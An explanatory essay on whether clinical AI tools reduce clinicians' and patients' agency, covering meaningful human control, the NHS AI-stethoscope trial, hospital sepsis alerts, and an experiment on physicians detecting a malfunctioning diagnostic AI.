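# Clinical AI and human agency: whether it takes decisions away from clinicians and patients, and what keeping a human in the loop requires

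## What agency means in clinical care, and the two arguments about AI

Clinical artificial intelligence (AI) is software that applies statistical models, usually built from earlier patients' records or images, to the care of new patients. Hospitals use it to mark possible cancers on scans and to estimate which patients are about to deteriorate. Doctors use it to draft notes and to suggest diagnoses they may have missed. Most of it is *clinical decision support*, which gives a clinician an alert, score, diagnosis or recommendation about a patient. People disagree about whether clinicians and patients still make their own decisions when they have this output, and much of the disagreement depends on what agency means.

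*Clinician agency* is a clinician's ability to form a judgement, act on it and answer for it. *Patient agency* is a patient's ability to understand, choose, refuse and contest what happens in their care. The two often go together, but even an ordinary prescription can involve one without the other.

Suppose a family doctor sees a man of 58 with slightly raised cholesterol. The practice's software estimates his risk of a heart attack and puts him just above the practice's threshold for prescribing a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug. The doctor thinks the estimate is too high because it uses a blood pressure reading taken on a day when he was in pain, but the practice's rules require her to prescribe the statin anyway. She explains all of this to him, including the side effects, and he decides not to take the drug. He has kept his agency, but she has lost most of hers. Now suppose instead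 that she is free to disregard the software. For reasons she could defend to any colleague, she does so and prescribes a different drug, but she doesn't tell him he has a choice. She has kept her agency, but he has little. The software performed identically in both cases, so we can't tell from its accuracy who kept their agency. The difference was in the *care pathway*, the sequence of steps and decisions that takes a patient from first contact to treatment and follow-up.

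### Kinds of tool, and where the person stands

Risk scores turn a patient's data into a probability, such as the chance of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Image readers search X-rays, ultrasound pictures or skin photographs for patterns. Language models produce text, such as a summary of a consultation or a list of possible diagnoses. Some systems carry out a step of care by themselves. Regulators treat these systems differently. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., BMJ, 2026) notes that diagnostic AI in radiology falls under the rules for medical device software, while emergency-department risk scores are often local products outside regulation. Many of the general-purpose language models used in primary care are also unregulated, according to the paper.

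*Towards meaningful human control. Using artificial intelligence in clinical decision making* (Braun, Hummel, Beck and colleagues, 2020) sorts decision support systems by how much they do unprompted. A conventional system takes in patient data and gives the clinician a statement to consider. An integrative system also gathers data on its own and writes its results into the patient's record. A fully automated system reaches the decision with no clinician directly present.

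With a *human in the loop*, a person must approve or change each AI output before it takes effect. With a *human on the loop*, the AI acts by itself while a person monitors it and can intervene. With a *human out of the loop*, the AI acts and no person reviews the individual case. The same tool can be used in more than one of these ways. A hospital could have a radiologist confirm every result from an image reader, or let the software clear normal-looking scans without anyone opening them.

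An *override* is a clinician's decision to act against an AI output. *Nominal review* is review recorded as a human decision even though the reviewer could not realistically have overridden the AI. *Who's really in the loop* (2026), an article in The Lancet, argues that human-in-the-loop oversight of health AI works more as "symbolic reassurance" than as protection.

Part of the worry concerns how people behave as reviewers. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) describes the clinician's role as changing "from decision-maker to AI reviewer". Instead of composing a diagnosis or a message to a patient, the clinician accepts, rejects or revises one that the software has produced. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated output with less checking than it needs. AHRQ says it is most likely under time pressure or a heavy workload, the same conditions hospitals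 often buy these tools to relieve. One countermeasure is *cognitive forcing*, a design that makes the clinician commit to a judgement before seeing the AI's. *Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to reject algorithmic advice even when one knows it to be more accurate. *Deskilling* is the loss of a skill through relying on a tool that performs it.

### The argument that AI diminishes agency

Critics seldom lay the argument out in full, but it goes roughly like this:

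1. A clinician has agency over a decision to the extent that she can form a judgement, act on it and answer for it. A patient has agency to the extent that he can understand, choose, refuse and contest.
2. An AI tool in the care pathway weakens these abilities by up to four routes: it shapes the clinician's judgement, it makes disagreement costly, it erodes skill, and it moves part of the decision to whoever built or configured the system.
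3. Ordinary clinical work does not supply the time, information or authority that would make good the loss.
4. So clinicians and patients have less agency than they had before the tool arrived, even where a clinician signs every decision.

The first premise is close to a definition. The second and third are empirical claims that could be true of one tool and false of another.

There is reasonable evidence that AI output shapes judgement. *Human-Centered AI in Healthcare* (Gerdes, 2025) reviews radiology research in which Dratsch and colleagues found automation bias among mammogram readers at every level of experience, though the most experienced overruled wrong AI predictions more often than the rest. AI output can also shape judgement when it agrees with the clinician. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* (Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Rosenbacke and colleagues on "false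 confirmation", where a clinician's first assessment is wrong, the AI output matches it, and the clinician stops looking. This is estimated to happen in 5% to 30% of clinical decisions, depending on how accurate the clinician and the system each are. Software that explained its output did not reduce the problem much. The estimate is too wide to say much about any particular tool, but false confirmation matters because counting overrides would never detect it.

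The case for skill loss rests partly on how much practice expertise needs. Gerdes reports that European guidelines require breast radiologists to read at least 1,000 mammograms a year to maintain their diagnostic skill, and at least 5,000 if they take part in screening programmes. If software removes the easy cases, radiologists see less of the normal variation that helps them learn to recognise disease. This is an inference from reading volumes, and confirming it would require a before-and-after comparison. If it is right, skill loss also adds to the other ways AI may reduce clinicians' agency, since a clinician who can no longer read a scan unaided has little basis for disagreeing with the software.

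Moving the decision elsewhere is easier to overlook. In the statin example, someone other than the doctor or the patient chose the threshold at which the practice prescribes. Ruiz-Hidalgo, Pujol Farriols and Elosua Llanos (2026), in a letter to a medical journal, write of decisions that are "generated, structured, or constrained by algorithms". "Structured" and "constrained" cover much software that nobody would describe as deciding anything. The effect can double for patients. Gerdes takes the term *double paternalism* from Lorenzini and colleagues to describe a physician following an accurate recommendation that she cannot explain, and the patient then following the physician.

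### A thyroid nodule

In a May 2026 BMJ example, Toro-Tobon and colleagues describe the burden of disagreeing with an AI tool. An endocrinologist (a specialist in hormonal disease) examines a patient's thyroid by ultrasound and sees a nodule that she judges to be a benign cyst. An AI tool flags it as highly suspicious of malignancy. If she accepts the flag, the patient may receive unnecessary and possibly harmful care. If she overrides it, she has to document the decision, reassure the patient and justify forgoing a biopsy. If she overrides it and the flag was correct, the patient comes to harm and she is liable for the delay in diagnosis and treatment.

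The BMJ authors give no numbers, but one can put the structure into a rough inequality. Let $p$ be her probability that the nodule is malignant, after she has taken the flag into account. Let $M$ be the harm to the patient of a missed cancer and $H$ the harm of a needless biopsy. On medical grounds alone she should skip the biopsy when

$$pM < (1-p)H.$$

Now add $B$, the work of justifying an override, and $L$, the extra liability she faces if she missed a cancer that the software had flagged. If she counts her own costs too, she skips the biopsy only when

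$$pM + pL + B < (1-p)H.$$

With invented values of $p = 0.02$, $M = 100$ and $H = 5$, the first inequality holds (2 against 4.9) and the patient goes home. With $L = 50$ and $B = 2$, the left side of the second inequality is 5, so the patient has a biopsy. The clinician's medical opinion is the same in both cases, but $L$ and $B$, which have nothing to do with the patient's health, change her decision. She can still form a judgement but has lost some of her ability to act on it.

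The endocrinologist in this example may be wrong. *The human variable* (2026), a commentary on a trial of AI for thyroid nodules, points out that diagnostic performance in thyroid ultrasound varies greatly with the operator's experience and scanning technique. If the tool reads scans better than she does, a rule that discourages overrides might save lives while reducing her agency. Clinicians can also face pressure not to follow the AI. *Artificial Intelligence in NICU and PICU*, a paper on intensive care for newborns and children, observes that clinicians are answerable for harm both when they follow AI advice and when they depart from standard protocol. It predicts that they will follow the AI only where it matches their own judgement and the protocol, which leaves the tool underused. The direction of the pressure therefore probably depends on which choice a court or an employer would judge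 more harshly.

The patient has no part in the dilemma as the BMJ article describes it. The endocrinologist could tell the patient that she sees a cyst, that the software marks it as suspicious, and that biopsy and a repeat scan are both options. This would not remove her liability, but it would let the patient choose, instead of leaving her to decide alone whether to follow the software.

### The counter-argument

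Defenders of these tools can build an argument of the same form:

1. A decision-support tool affects a patient only if people order the examination, interpret the output and act on it.
2. Formal authority to accept or override the output stays with the clinician, who remains answerable for the result.
3. Clinicians have long relied on laboratory tests, guidelines and colleagues' opinions, and this did not end their agency. Better information lets them do more of what they intend.
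4. So a tool that informs a decision leaves agency where it was, and may enlarge it.

AMIE, a conversational diagnostic system that Google DeepMind introduced in January 2024, illustrates the first premise well. It outperformed primary care physicians on 30 of 32 criteria for diagnostic conversation. But the conversations were by text, with unlimited time and no real patients, and *Beyond autonomy*, a perspective article in a radiology journal, adds that AMIE cannot prescribe and carries no clinical responsibility. The premise describes software with a human in the loop, but it fails for systems that act by themselves, such as the AI already renewing prescriptions in a Utah pilot.

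Clinicians' accounts of authority fit the second premise. *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making* reports on British interviews and focus groups in which most participants thought that clinicians should bear ultimate responsibility for outcomes. "I'm the one signing the treatment orders," one doctor said, then asked how much of the blame for wrong advice should fall on the developers. A signature is weak evidence of agency because a person can be answerable for a decision they had little power over.

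The comparison with older tools is the strongest part of the case. Few physicians could describe the chemistry of a blood test they order every day, but they can answer for using it because they know roughly how often it is wrong. Gerdes accepts similar reasoning for opaque AI models, provided that developers validate them to a standard comparable to a randomised trial and supply an approximate explanation of each output. Omeljančiuk and colleagues, who are otherwise wary of these systems, argue that when a tool demonstrably reduces error, declining to use it without justification is a failure of professional responsibility. Some clinicians in the focus groups behind *Artificial Intelligence in Eating Disorder Treatment* doubted that human decisions are more transparent or reliable than those of AI.

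A blood test, however, gives the clinician a quantity to interpret, whereas an AI flag on a nodule answers the question she was asking herself. Only the flag can therefore take the place of her judgement. A guideline also answers that question, but it comes with printed reasons, and she can check whether they apply. Braun and colleagues think that as AI systems grow more complex, it becomes less plausible to expect a clinician to query their output at all. On this point, the comparison with older tools supports some AI outputs, such as a well-validated probability, better than it supports a bare verdict.

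Patients may also gain agency. Some ethicists object to software that ranks treatments, because the ranking nudges patients and does not start from their own values. Gerdes replies that an unranked list can be worse. A patient who compares $n$ treatments two at a time faces $n(n-1)/2$ comparisons, or ten for five treatments, and may give up from exhaustion. Her example is XDECIDE, a cancer system in which human experts discuss the AI-ranked therapies, then the patient and oncologist receive a report and each suggest the treatment they prefer. Gerdes seems right about overload, but her argument is weaker if the patient never learns what the ranking optimises.

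Nobody disputes that the endocrinologist has the formal authority to leave the nodule alone. The two arguments differ on whether that authority gives the endocrinologist real power to change the result, and answering that requires an account of control that covers more than whether a human was present.

### Meaningful human control: tracking and tracing

The best-developed account of human control comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, where diplomats and campaigners called for "meaningful human control" without agreeing on what it meant. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) argue that being in the loop is not enough, because a person who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on is in the loop but controls very little. They adapt a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza,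 who hold that a person is responsible for an action when the mechanism that produced it responds to reasons and is the person's own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven expand the "mechanism" to include machines, interfaces and the people who work with them. They define *meaningful human control* as control in which the system responds to human reasons and one can identify an informed person who is answerable for what it does.

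**Tracking** requires that a decision-making system be "responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances". This means that if the relevant facts or reasons had been different, the system's behavior would have changed to match. An accurate system can still fail this test. One classifier gave good results in separating photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies, but it was detecting the snow that happened to be behind most of the wolves. It would have classified a husky in snow as a wolf.

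An account of agency in clinical care has to cover reasons as well as facts. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, imagine a patient of 75 with a small blood clot in the lung, chronic kidney disease and a history of gastrointestinal bleeding. In their example, a well-validated AI system recommends a full dose of blood thinners. The physician prefers close monitoring, partly because the patient has had bad experiences with such drugs and fears bleeding. The software compares the case with data from similar patients, and on this description the fear is not among its inputs, so its recommendation would be the same if the patient were unafraid. The care pathway as a whole can still take the fear into account, as long as the physician listens to the patient and is free to act on what she hears. A rule that she must defer to the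 software would prevent this. Pozzi and colleagues allow that deferring, overruling or asking a second physician may each be right, and that both the physician and the system may be partly wrong.

*Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) identifies a difficulty with the idea of tracking reasons, which is that reasons do not always single out one best option. Someone choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist may find that neither is better, but that they are not equal either. The clot may be such a case, because clinical guidelines leave the treatment open and there is no obvious common scale for weighing fear of bleeding against the risk of another clot. If so, software that returns a single recommendation settles a question that the reasons left open. An interview study of physicians takes its title from a complaint of this kind, *Many roads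 lead to Rome and the Artificial Intelligence only shows me one road*. Patients also have their strongest claim to decide in such cases, since if medicine does not determine the answer, the person who will live with it is the obvious one to choose.

**Tracing** requires at least one person among those who design, deploy or use the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how this fails in an army. The programmers know the weapon's limits but regard its use as the commanders' business, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Much the same could happen between a software company and a hospital ward. Closing this gap takes more than naming a responsible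 person. As Kozlovski explains, that person needs the training and the practical means to act on the responsibility. In his example of someone without them, a manager who follows an opaque hiring tool can report that it advised rejection but cannot say why, and so only passes on its verdict. A clinician who tells a patient that "the system flagged it" is in much the same position.

Neither condition requires the answerable person to be nearby or to approve each case. A system could therefore in principle be under meaningful control with no human in the loop, or fail both conditions even though a clinician approves every output. Meeting both conditions also does not make a system good, because it may track bad reasons.

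Braun and colleagues applied the idea to clinical care in 2020. They hold that AI decision support shifts agency in three relationships. It shapes expectations between clinician and machine, and can alter the clinician's authority. It gives clinician and patient more evidence to weigh together, sometimes against what they had already agreed. It also creates a new relationship between patient and machine, in which the patient's data feed a system that then influences the patient's care. Under their version of meaningful human control, people keep the authority to decide, so choices about treatment, how to allocate resources and how to weigh risks need human reflection and approval. They also foresaw the endocrinologist's problem, warning that the burden of proof might move to the clinician who deviates from the tool's advice. They think whether this is objectionable depends on whether sound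 evidence shows that relying on the tool serves patients better in that setting, and on whether clinician and patient deliberate together about the remaining risks.

Pozzi and Santoni de Sio (2026), in *Epistemic Justice as a Condition for Meaningful Human Control Over Medical AI*, find this too general to establish whether a given clinician controls a given tool. Hille, Hummel and Braun (2023), in *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health*, had already concluded from a systematic review that health care lacked a robust concept of such control. More practical lists have followed, such as the four conditions in Duke Health's *Comment*: knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them and the practical ability to intervene. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio return to tracking. They argue that a system cannot respond to reasons that never reach it, so control fails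 wherever patients or clinicians are not taken seriously as sources of knowledge, which philosophers call epistemic injustice. Hummel, in *Privilege Under Review* (2026), objects that such charges need demonstrable support in each context, because without it there is reason to think that no injustice has occurred. This demand is fair, and it applies equally to the claim that clinicians lack the time, information or authority to resist the software they use.

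## Tools that depend on staff to work: the NHS stethoscope trial and hospital sepsis alerts

Defenders of clinical AI say that a decision-support tool affects a patient only if people use it. A large trial in Britain's National Health Service (NHS) came close to testing this directly, because most of the practices given the tool stopped using it or hardly used it.

### The stethoscope trial

The tool was a stethoscope with electrodes and a microphone. A clinician holds it against the patient's chest for 15 seconds to record the heart's sounds and electrical activity. An app on the clinician's phone sends the recording to three algorithms, each of which returns a yes or a no. They check for the most common form of heart failure (in which the heart pumps weakly), atrial fibrillation (an abnormal rhythm that raises the risk of stroke) and heart valve disease. The main hope was to find heart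 failure earlier. According to the British Heart Foundation's *AI stethoscope can detect three heart conditions in 15 seconds*, more than 70% of British patients with heart failure are diagnosed only after an emergency trip to hospital, although half of these patients had already had symptoms or seen a primary care professional.

Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2026) report the trial in The Lancet, in *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*. They randomised whole practices, giving the device to 96 practices with 701,933 registered patients while 109 practices with 851,242 patients continued usual care. The researchers counted new diagnoses of heart failure in the patients' records. The trial protocol, published under the same title (Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2025), required little of the practices. Clinicians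 got one training session and used the device at their own discretion, with no set expectation that they would use it.

After 12 months, the rate of new heart failure diagnoses in practices with the stethoscope was 0.94 times the rate in the others (95% confidence interval 0.86 to 1.02). The researchers had planned the trial to detect a 22% rise, which they considered clinically meaningful, but the upper end of the interval is a 2% rise. The share of diagnoses made in the community rather than in hospital didn't improve either. Hinze reports in *Use of AI-enabled stethoscopes in primary care examined* that the randomised comparison also showed no significant increase in diagnoses of atrial fibrillation or valve disease.

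The obvious explanation is that clinicians seldom used the device. Over the year, 972 clinicians recorded 12,725 examinations, or about 13 each. Five practices made 34% of the recordings, according to Pillay in *The Algorithm Is Not Enough!*, so most practices used the device less than this average suggests. Accounts differ on how many practices stopped using it. Digital Health's *AI stethoscope study published in The Lancet* (2026) reports that after 12 months 70% had stopped or used it infrequently. *AI-stethoscoop werkt, maar heeft weinig invloed op praktijk*, in the Dutch magazine ICT&health, reports that 40% had stopped completely and another 40% used it little. The two articles may define light use differently, but in both, a large majority of practices used the device little or not at all.

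The reasons were practical. Clinicians had to type the algorithms' results into the patient's record by hand and arrange any follow-up tests themselves. ICT&health reports that 61% of clinicians named poor fit with their working routine as an important barrier. Pillay adds that it was sometimes hard to capture a clean signal, and that clinicians thought a link to the electronic record would increase use more than financial incentives would. Algorithm aversion may have played some part, but clinicians who trusted the algorithms could have had all the same complaints.

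### What happened to the patients who were examined

The trial was first reported as a success. At a cardiology congress in August 2025, the researchers compared patients examined with the device with similar patients from the control practices. The examined patients were 2.33 times as likely to be diagnosed with heart failure (95% confidence interval 1.28 to 4.26), 3.45 times as likely to be diagnosed with atrial fibrillation and 1.92 times as likely to be diagnosed with valve disease. The BBC and the Guardian based their reports on this comparison. Thomas Lumley, a biostatistician at the University of Auckland, points out in StatsChat's *Waiting for the details* (2026) that the trial had already finished by the time of the congress. The congress presentation and the headline result in The Lancet differed only in the choice of analysis.

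The comparison among users is weaker evidence because patients were not randomly selected for examination. Randomisation makes the two groups of practices alike on average, including in ways nobody measured, but within a practice the GP (general practitioner, or family doctor) chose which patients to examine. A GP who is already worried about a breathless patient is more likely to use the device, and also more likely to order the blood test that leads to a diagnosis, whatever the device shows. The researchers matched examined patients to controls on recorded characteristics, but a GP's suspicion often isn't in the record. Lumley raises two further problems. The controls needed only to have had a face-to-face consultation, which may not have included a heart examination, and the researchers could link only about half of the examined patients to the data they needed.

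One can check roughly whether the two results fit together. Suppose that, without the device, the examined patients would have accounted for a share $f$ of a practice's heart failure diagnoses, and that the device multiplies their rate of diagnosis by $r$. The practice's total then changes by a factor of

$$1 + f(r-1).$$

There were about 1.8 examinations for every 100 registered patients. If the examined patients were no sicker than anyone else, $f$ would be about 0.018, and $r = 2.33$ would raise the total by 2.4%. But they had symptoms such as breathlessness and swollen legs, so $f$ was presumably higher. At $f = 0.05$, the total would rise by nearly 7%, well outside the interval from the randomised comparison. With the same $f$ and $r = 1.28$, the bottom of the interval among users, it would rise by only 1.4%, which the trial was far too small to detect. These estimates are rough because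 they ignore when in the year each examination took place.

 

Still, the arithmetic suggests that the device's true effect on the examined patients was smaller than 2.33. It also shows that the randomised result is poor evidence of what the stethoscope does for a GP who uses it every day, although it is good evidence of what happens when a health service hands out the device with one training session.

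Other findings on the device are mixed. Digital Health reports that a blood test or scan showed two-thirds of the people it flagged for heart failure did not have it. Hinze describes a separate study of 357 older patients in which an AI stethoscope detected 92.3% of cases of significant valve disease, compared with 46.2% for an ordinary one. That study had only 13 such cases, and several of its authors were current or former employees of the manufacturer. Trained study co-ordinators, not GPs, operated the AI stethoscope, so the study avoided the problem that made the device fail in the NHS.

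An American trial called EAGLE tested a tool that created less work for staff. Its algorithm read electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) for signs of a weakly pumping heart. According to the review *Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs*, EAGLE delivered the results through the electronic record and left clinicians to decide whether to order a confirmatory scan. *Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care* reports that clinicians with access to the algorithm newly diagnosed the condition in 2.1% of patients, compared with 1.6% in the comparison group. EAGLE and the NHS stethoscope trial differ in country, test and target condition, so the contrast can't prove that record integration made the difference. But EAGLE does show that a tool can save clinicians work and still leave the next decision to them.

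In TRICORDER, GPs could decline to use the tool with almost no consequence for themselves, and any harm from that choice fell on their patients. Patients gave verbal consent to the examination, as they would for an ordinary stethoscope, so they could refuse it. Patients whose practice did not use the device had no say in that decision and probably never learned that the device existed. If it works, some of them were diagnosed later than they could have been. Others avoided a false alarm and the tests that follow one.

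### Needing people's work and needing their judgement

TRICORDER supports the defenders' premise, since the algorithms did nothing for patients whom no GP examined with the device. But the premise doesn't distinguish between two kinds of dependence. A tool depends on people's *work* if nothing happens to the patient until someone carries out a step, such as holding a stethoscope or setting up a drip. It depends on their *judgement* if someone's conclusion about the case determines what happens to the patient.

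A tool needs a clinician's judgement as well as her work if the treatment would change when she took a different view of the patient, with the tool's output held fixed. If she would have to carry out the same step anyway, the tool needs only her work. This test applies the tracking condition from the account of meaningful human control to one person at one step. A GP whose stethoscope flagged heart failure could still decide that the flag was wrong and order nothing, so TRICORDER needed GPs' judgement as well as their work.

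The counter-argument holds only if staff exercise judgement as well as act. A nurse can take the action a tool depends on without having decided anything. Sepsis alerts illustrate the difference well, because the person who does the work often lacks the authority to disagree.

### From score to bedside

Sepsis can kill within hours and is hard to recognise early, so hospitals have long wanted software that warns of it. Early alerts performed poorly. Epic supplied a sepsis model with its electronic record, which many American hospitals use. In 2021, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an independent test of the model in JAMA Internal Medicine. Across 38,455 hospital stays, it missed 67% of the patients with sepsis while raising alerts on 18% of all stays. Only about one in eight patients with an alert had sepsis. Epic has since revised the model,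 so these figures don't describe what hospitals run now, but they help explain why staff grew sceptical. Gabriel Wardi, who leads sepsis care at a Californian hospital system, recalls in UC San Diego Health's *Artificial intelligence has the potential to transform medical care* that early alerts there were wrong almost all the time.

Duke University's hospital in North Carolina built its own system, Sepsis Watch, and began using it in November 2018. The model uses vital signs, laboratory results and medical history from the patient's record to estimate the chance of sepsis within the next four hours. High-risk patients appear on a dashboard. A nurse from a rapid response team based outside the emergency department reviews the case and alerts the emergency physician. The physician decides whether to treat, and if so, a bedside nurse gives the antibiotics and fluids.

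In *Repairing Innovation*, Madeleine Clare Elish and Elizabeth Anne Watkins studied how this worked in practice. The tool disrupted the usual relations between staff, because a nurse from another team was now telling a physician which of the physician's own patients might be in danger. Elish and Watkins found that the rapid response nurses did most of the work of repairing those relations. They managed the difference in rank and chose carefully how to present a risk score to a doctor, and this work often went unseen and undervalued. Data & Society's *Disruption and Repair* adds that the nurses also used their knowledge of the emergency team's schedules.

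In *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*, Dina Sarro, one of the nurses, says that when physicians asked why the software had flagged a patient as needing attention, "I wouldn't have a good answer because it's based on an algorithm." Like Kozlovski's hiring manager, she could pass on the conclusion but not the reasons for it, though the physicians could examine the patient and decide for themselves.

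This research is ethnographic. For an earlier paper on the tool, Elish (2018) drew on about 20 hours of interviews and 15 hours of observation, in collaboration with the Duke team. She also co-wrote the team's own paper on the system, *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019). Fieldwork on this scale can reveal work that no one had planned for, but it can't show how often a nurse's persuasion changed a patient's treatment.

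At Duke, then, physicians could use their own judgement and decline a warning, though this meant an awkward conversation with a nurse. The nurse had little choice about having that conversation, and faced most of the physician's doubts about software she hadn't built. If the physician dismissed a correct warning, the patient's care was delayed.

The nurses' work also seems to have affected results, though the evidence is weak. Naked Capitalism's *Coffee Break* (2025) quotes a report that deaths among Duke's sepsis patients were 27% below the expected rate. That comparison has no control group, so other improvements in care could account for some of the difference. The same report describes Summa Health's attempt to use Sepsis Watch in Ohio. Duke had four nurses dedicated to the system around the clock, but Summa could afford only one, who watched the dashboard from 6 a.m. to 2 p.m. on weekdays.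 Rapid response nurses with other duties covered the remaining hours. According to the blog, the tool worked less well there. Staffing is a plausible reason, but the two hospitals surely differ in other ways.

### Nurses who thought the alert was wrong

Adam Hart, a nurse at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada, had less room to disagree than Duke's physicians. As he tells it in Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, he was listening to an ambulance crew's report on an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure when a sepsis flag appeared in the hospital's system. The charge nurse told him to get her into a room immediately. The hospital's protocol called for a large dose of intravenous fluid. Hart then found that she was on dialysis, so her kidneys could not clear the extra fluid. According to the South Florida Times, he raised this with the supervising nurse,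 who told him to follow the protocol. A physician who happened to be nearby intervened, and the patient received a slow infusion instead.

The hospital needed Hart to connect the drip, but it didn't need his judgement. He had noticed the one fact about the patient that should have changed her treatment, but the treatment stayed the same until someone with more authority noticed it too. If the physician had been in another room, Hart would have had to either obey and risk harming the patient or refuse and risk his standing with his employer.

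Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in California, gives a similar account. When an alert flagged one of her patients for sepsis, she was sure that it was wrong and that the algorithm had failed to allow for the patient's leukaemia. Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI* reports that hospital rules required nurses to follow the protocol after an alert, and that she would have needed a physician's approval to override it. She needed no approval to comply, so in terms of the thyroid example, the burden of justifying an override, $B$, was high for her and the burden of complying was zero. False alarms cause problems even when nobody acts on them, and the magazine of her union, National Nurses United, complains about the time nurses spend responding to them.

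There are reasons to be cautious about these accounts. Beebe sits on one of her union's professional committees, and the union campaigns on the issue. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1374* (2026) describes Hart's alert only as "purportedly" generated by AI, and a simple rule about blood pressure could have produced the same flag. Nurses are also more likely to tell reporters about an alert they rightly doubted than one they wrongly doubted, so these two stories can't show how often nurses are right when they disagree with an alert.

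There is also a case for strict protocols, because delay makes septic shock more deadly and a nurse may be too tired or too junior to see the danger. If the alerts were accurate enough, letting each nurse decide might lead to more deaths. But this is an argument for requiring everyone to act at once, and a protocol could do that while still letting a nurse who finds a dialysis catheter pause the fluids and call a physician, instead of having to rely on one passing by.

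Defenders of the software could fairly reply that the hospitals wrote these rules. The alert was only a flag, and the protocol turned it into an order, so one can't judge whether a sepsis model diminishes agency without looking at the rules around it. But this distinction is little help to the nurse, who has to deal with the alert and the rule together.

### More recent sepsis tools

Some newer systems involve clinicians' judgement more deliberately. TREWS, a sepsis tool studied by researchers at Johns Hopkins University, prompts clinicians to confirm or reject its alerts. The American Medical Association's *What it takes for doctors to trust AI-triggered sepsis alerts* reports that when clinicians confirmed an alert within three hours, the median time to the first antibiotic order was nearly two hours shorter than for other patients with sepsis. This comparison has the same weakness as the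 one among users in TRICORDER. Clinicians probably confirm alerts fastest when patients are obviously ill, and they would have treated those patients quickly anyway.

At UC San Diego, Wardi and his colleagues tried to reduce needless alerts by aiming their model at uncertain cases. In *Does AI-Driven Tool Improve Evidence-Based Care and Reduce Sepsis Mortality?*, Wardi gives the example of a patient whose symptoms might point to heart failure, pancreatitis, dehydration or infection. As new results arrive, the patient's score may cross the model's threshold and trigger an advisory to the nurse. The algorithm isn't needed for a patient who arrives with a fever, a racing heart and low blood pressure. Focusing on uncertain cases uses the software where a second opinion is most useful, but it also sends alerts about the hardest cases to nurses, who would have the least freedom to question them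 in a hospital with rules like Beebe's.

The best recent evidence comes from CONCERN, an early warning system for patients who are getting worse. It looks in the record for signs that staff are worried, such as a nurse or an assistant checking a patient's vital signs more often than the routine demands. In UCSF CODEX's *Editor's Pick*, the nurse researcher Kelly Gleason discusses a randomised trial in which the system significantly reduced deaths and sepsis. Because the trial was randomised, clinicians did not choose which patients to compare. CONCERN cannot produce a warning without nurses' judgement. If nurses made their extra checks only when software told them to, the system would presumably lose much of the information it relies on.

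The measures hospitals use may not show when staff stop using their own judgement. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review of 140 studies, describes an evaluation of a sepsis alert. The evaluation tracked the ratio of alerts to actions, how often staff started the protocol, and deaths from sepsis. If Hart had given the full dose of fluid, that would have counted as a success on the first two measures.

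## Whether physicians notice a failing AI: the heart-sound experiment

Adam Hart, the Nevada nurse, knew that the sepsis protocol was wrong for his patient but lacked the authority to change it. A clinician with full authority can still follow a bad output because she doesn't notice that it is bad. AHRQ points out that the human-in-the-loop model assumes people will be "effective and consistent reviewers" of AI output, and that they sometimes aren't.

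Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* by giving physicians an AI that gradually stopped working.

### Forty heart sounds

The 48 participants listened to recorded heart sounds through headphones and classified each one as normal or abnormal. The 40 recordings were split into four blocks of ten, and five in each block were abnormal. Participants could replay a recording as often as they liked, and they saw two graphs of the sound along with the AI's classification. They read in the instructions that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, a figure taken from a published system.

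The researchers set the AI's verdicts by hand to control the errors. The AI was right on 90% of the recordings in the first block, 60% in the second, 50% in the third and none in the last. Most of the early errors were false alarms. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with the graphs of a different recording, as an extra clue that something had gone badly wrong.

The researchers randomly assigned half of the participants to see the AI's verdict before they heard the recording. The other half answered first, then saw the verdict and could change their answer. The researchers expected this second procedure, called cognitive forcing, to help people catch the AI's errors.

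Average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last, where guessing would have scored 50%. Cognitive forcing, which had participants answer before seeing the AI's verdict, did not help. In the last block, these participants were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the verdict first. A rough 95% confidence interval for this gap, calculated from the spread of scores in each group, runs from about −2 to 27 percentage points. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that cognitive forcing made people worse, but it also makes a benefit in that block unlikely.

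Few participants realised that the system had become less reliable. Afterwards, six of the 48 (12.5%) mentioned it without prompting. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 (37.5%) said they had noticed.

### Why so few noticed

Participants got no feedback on their answers, but they could have noticed how often they disagreed with the AI. Suppose a physician judges 80% of recordings correctly on her own, and her errors are unrelated to the AI's. She should expect to disagree with a 96% accurate system about twice in ten recordings. In this experiment, she would have disagreed with the AI about three times in the first block, four in the second, five in the third and eight in the last.

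The participants who answered first were well placed to notice the AI's decline, because they had committed to an answer before seeing each AI verdict. Yet only eight of those 24 reported it, even when asked. Their initial answers stayed about as accurate throughout, but their confidence in those answers fell, and fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led physicians to doubt their own judgement instead of the AI.

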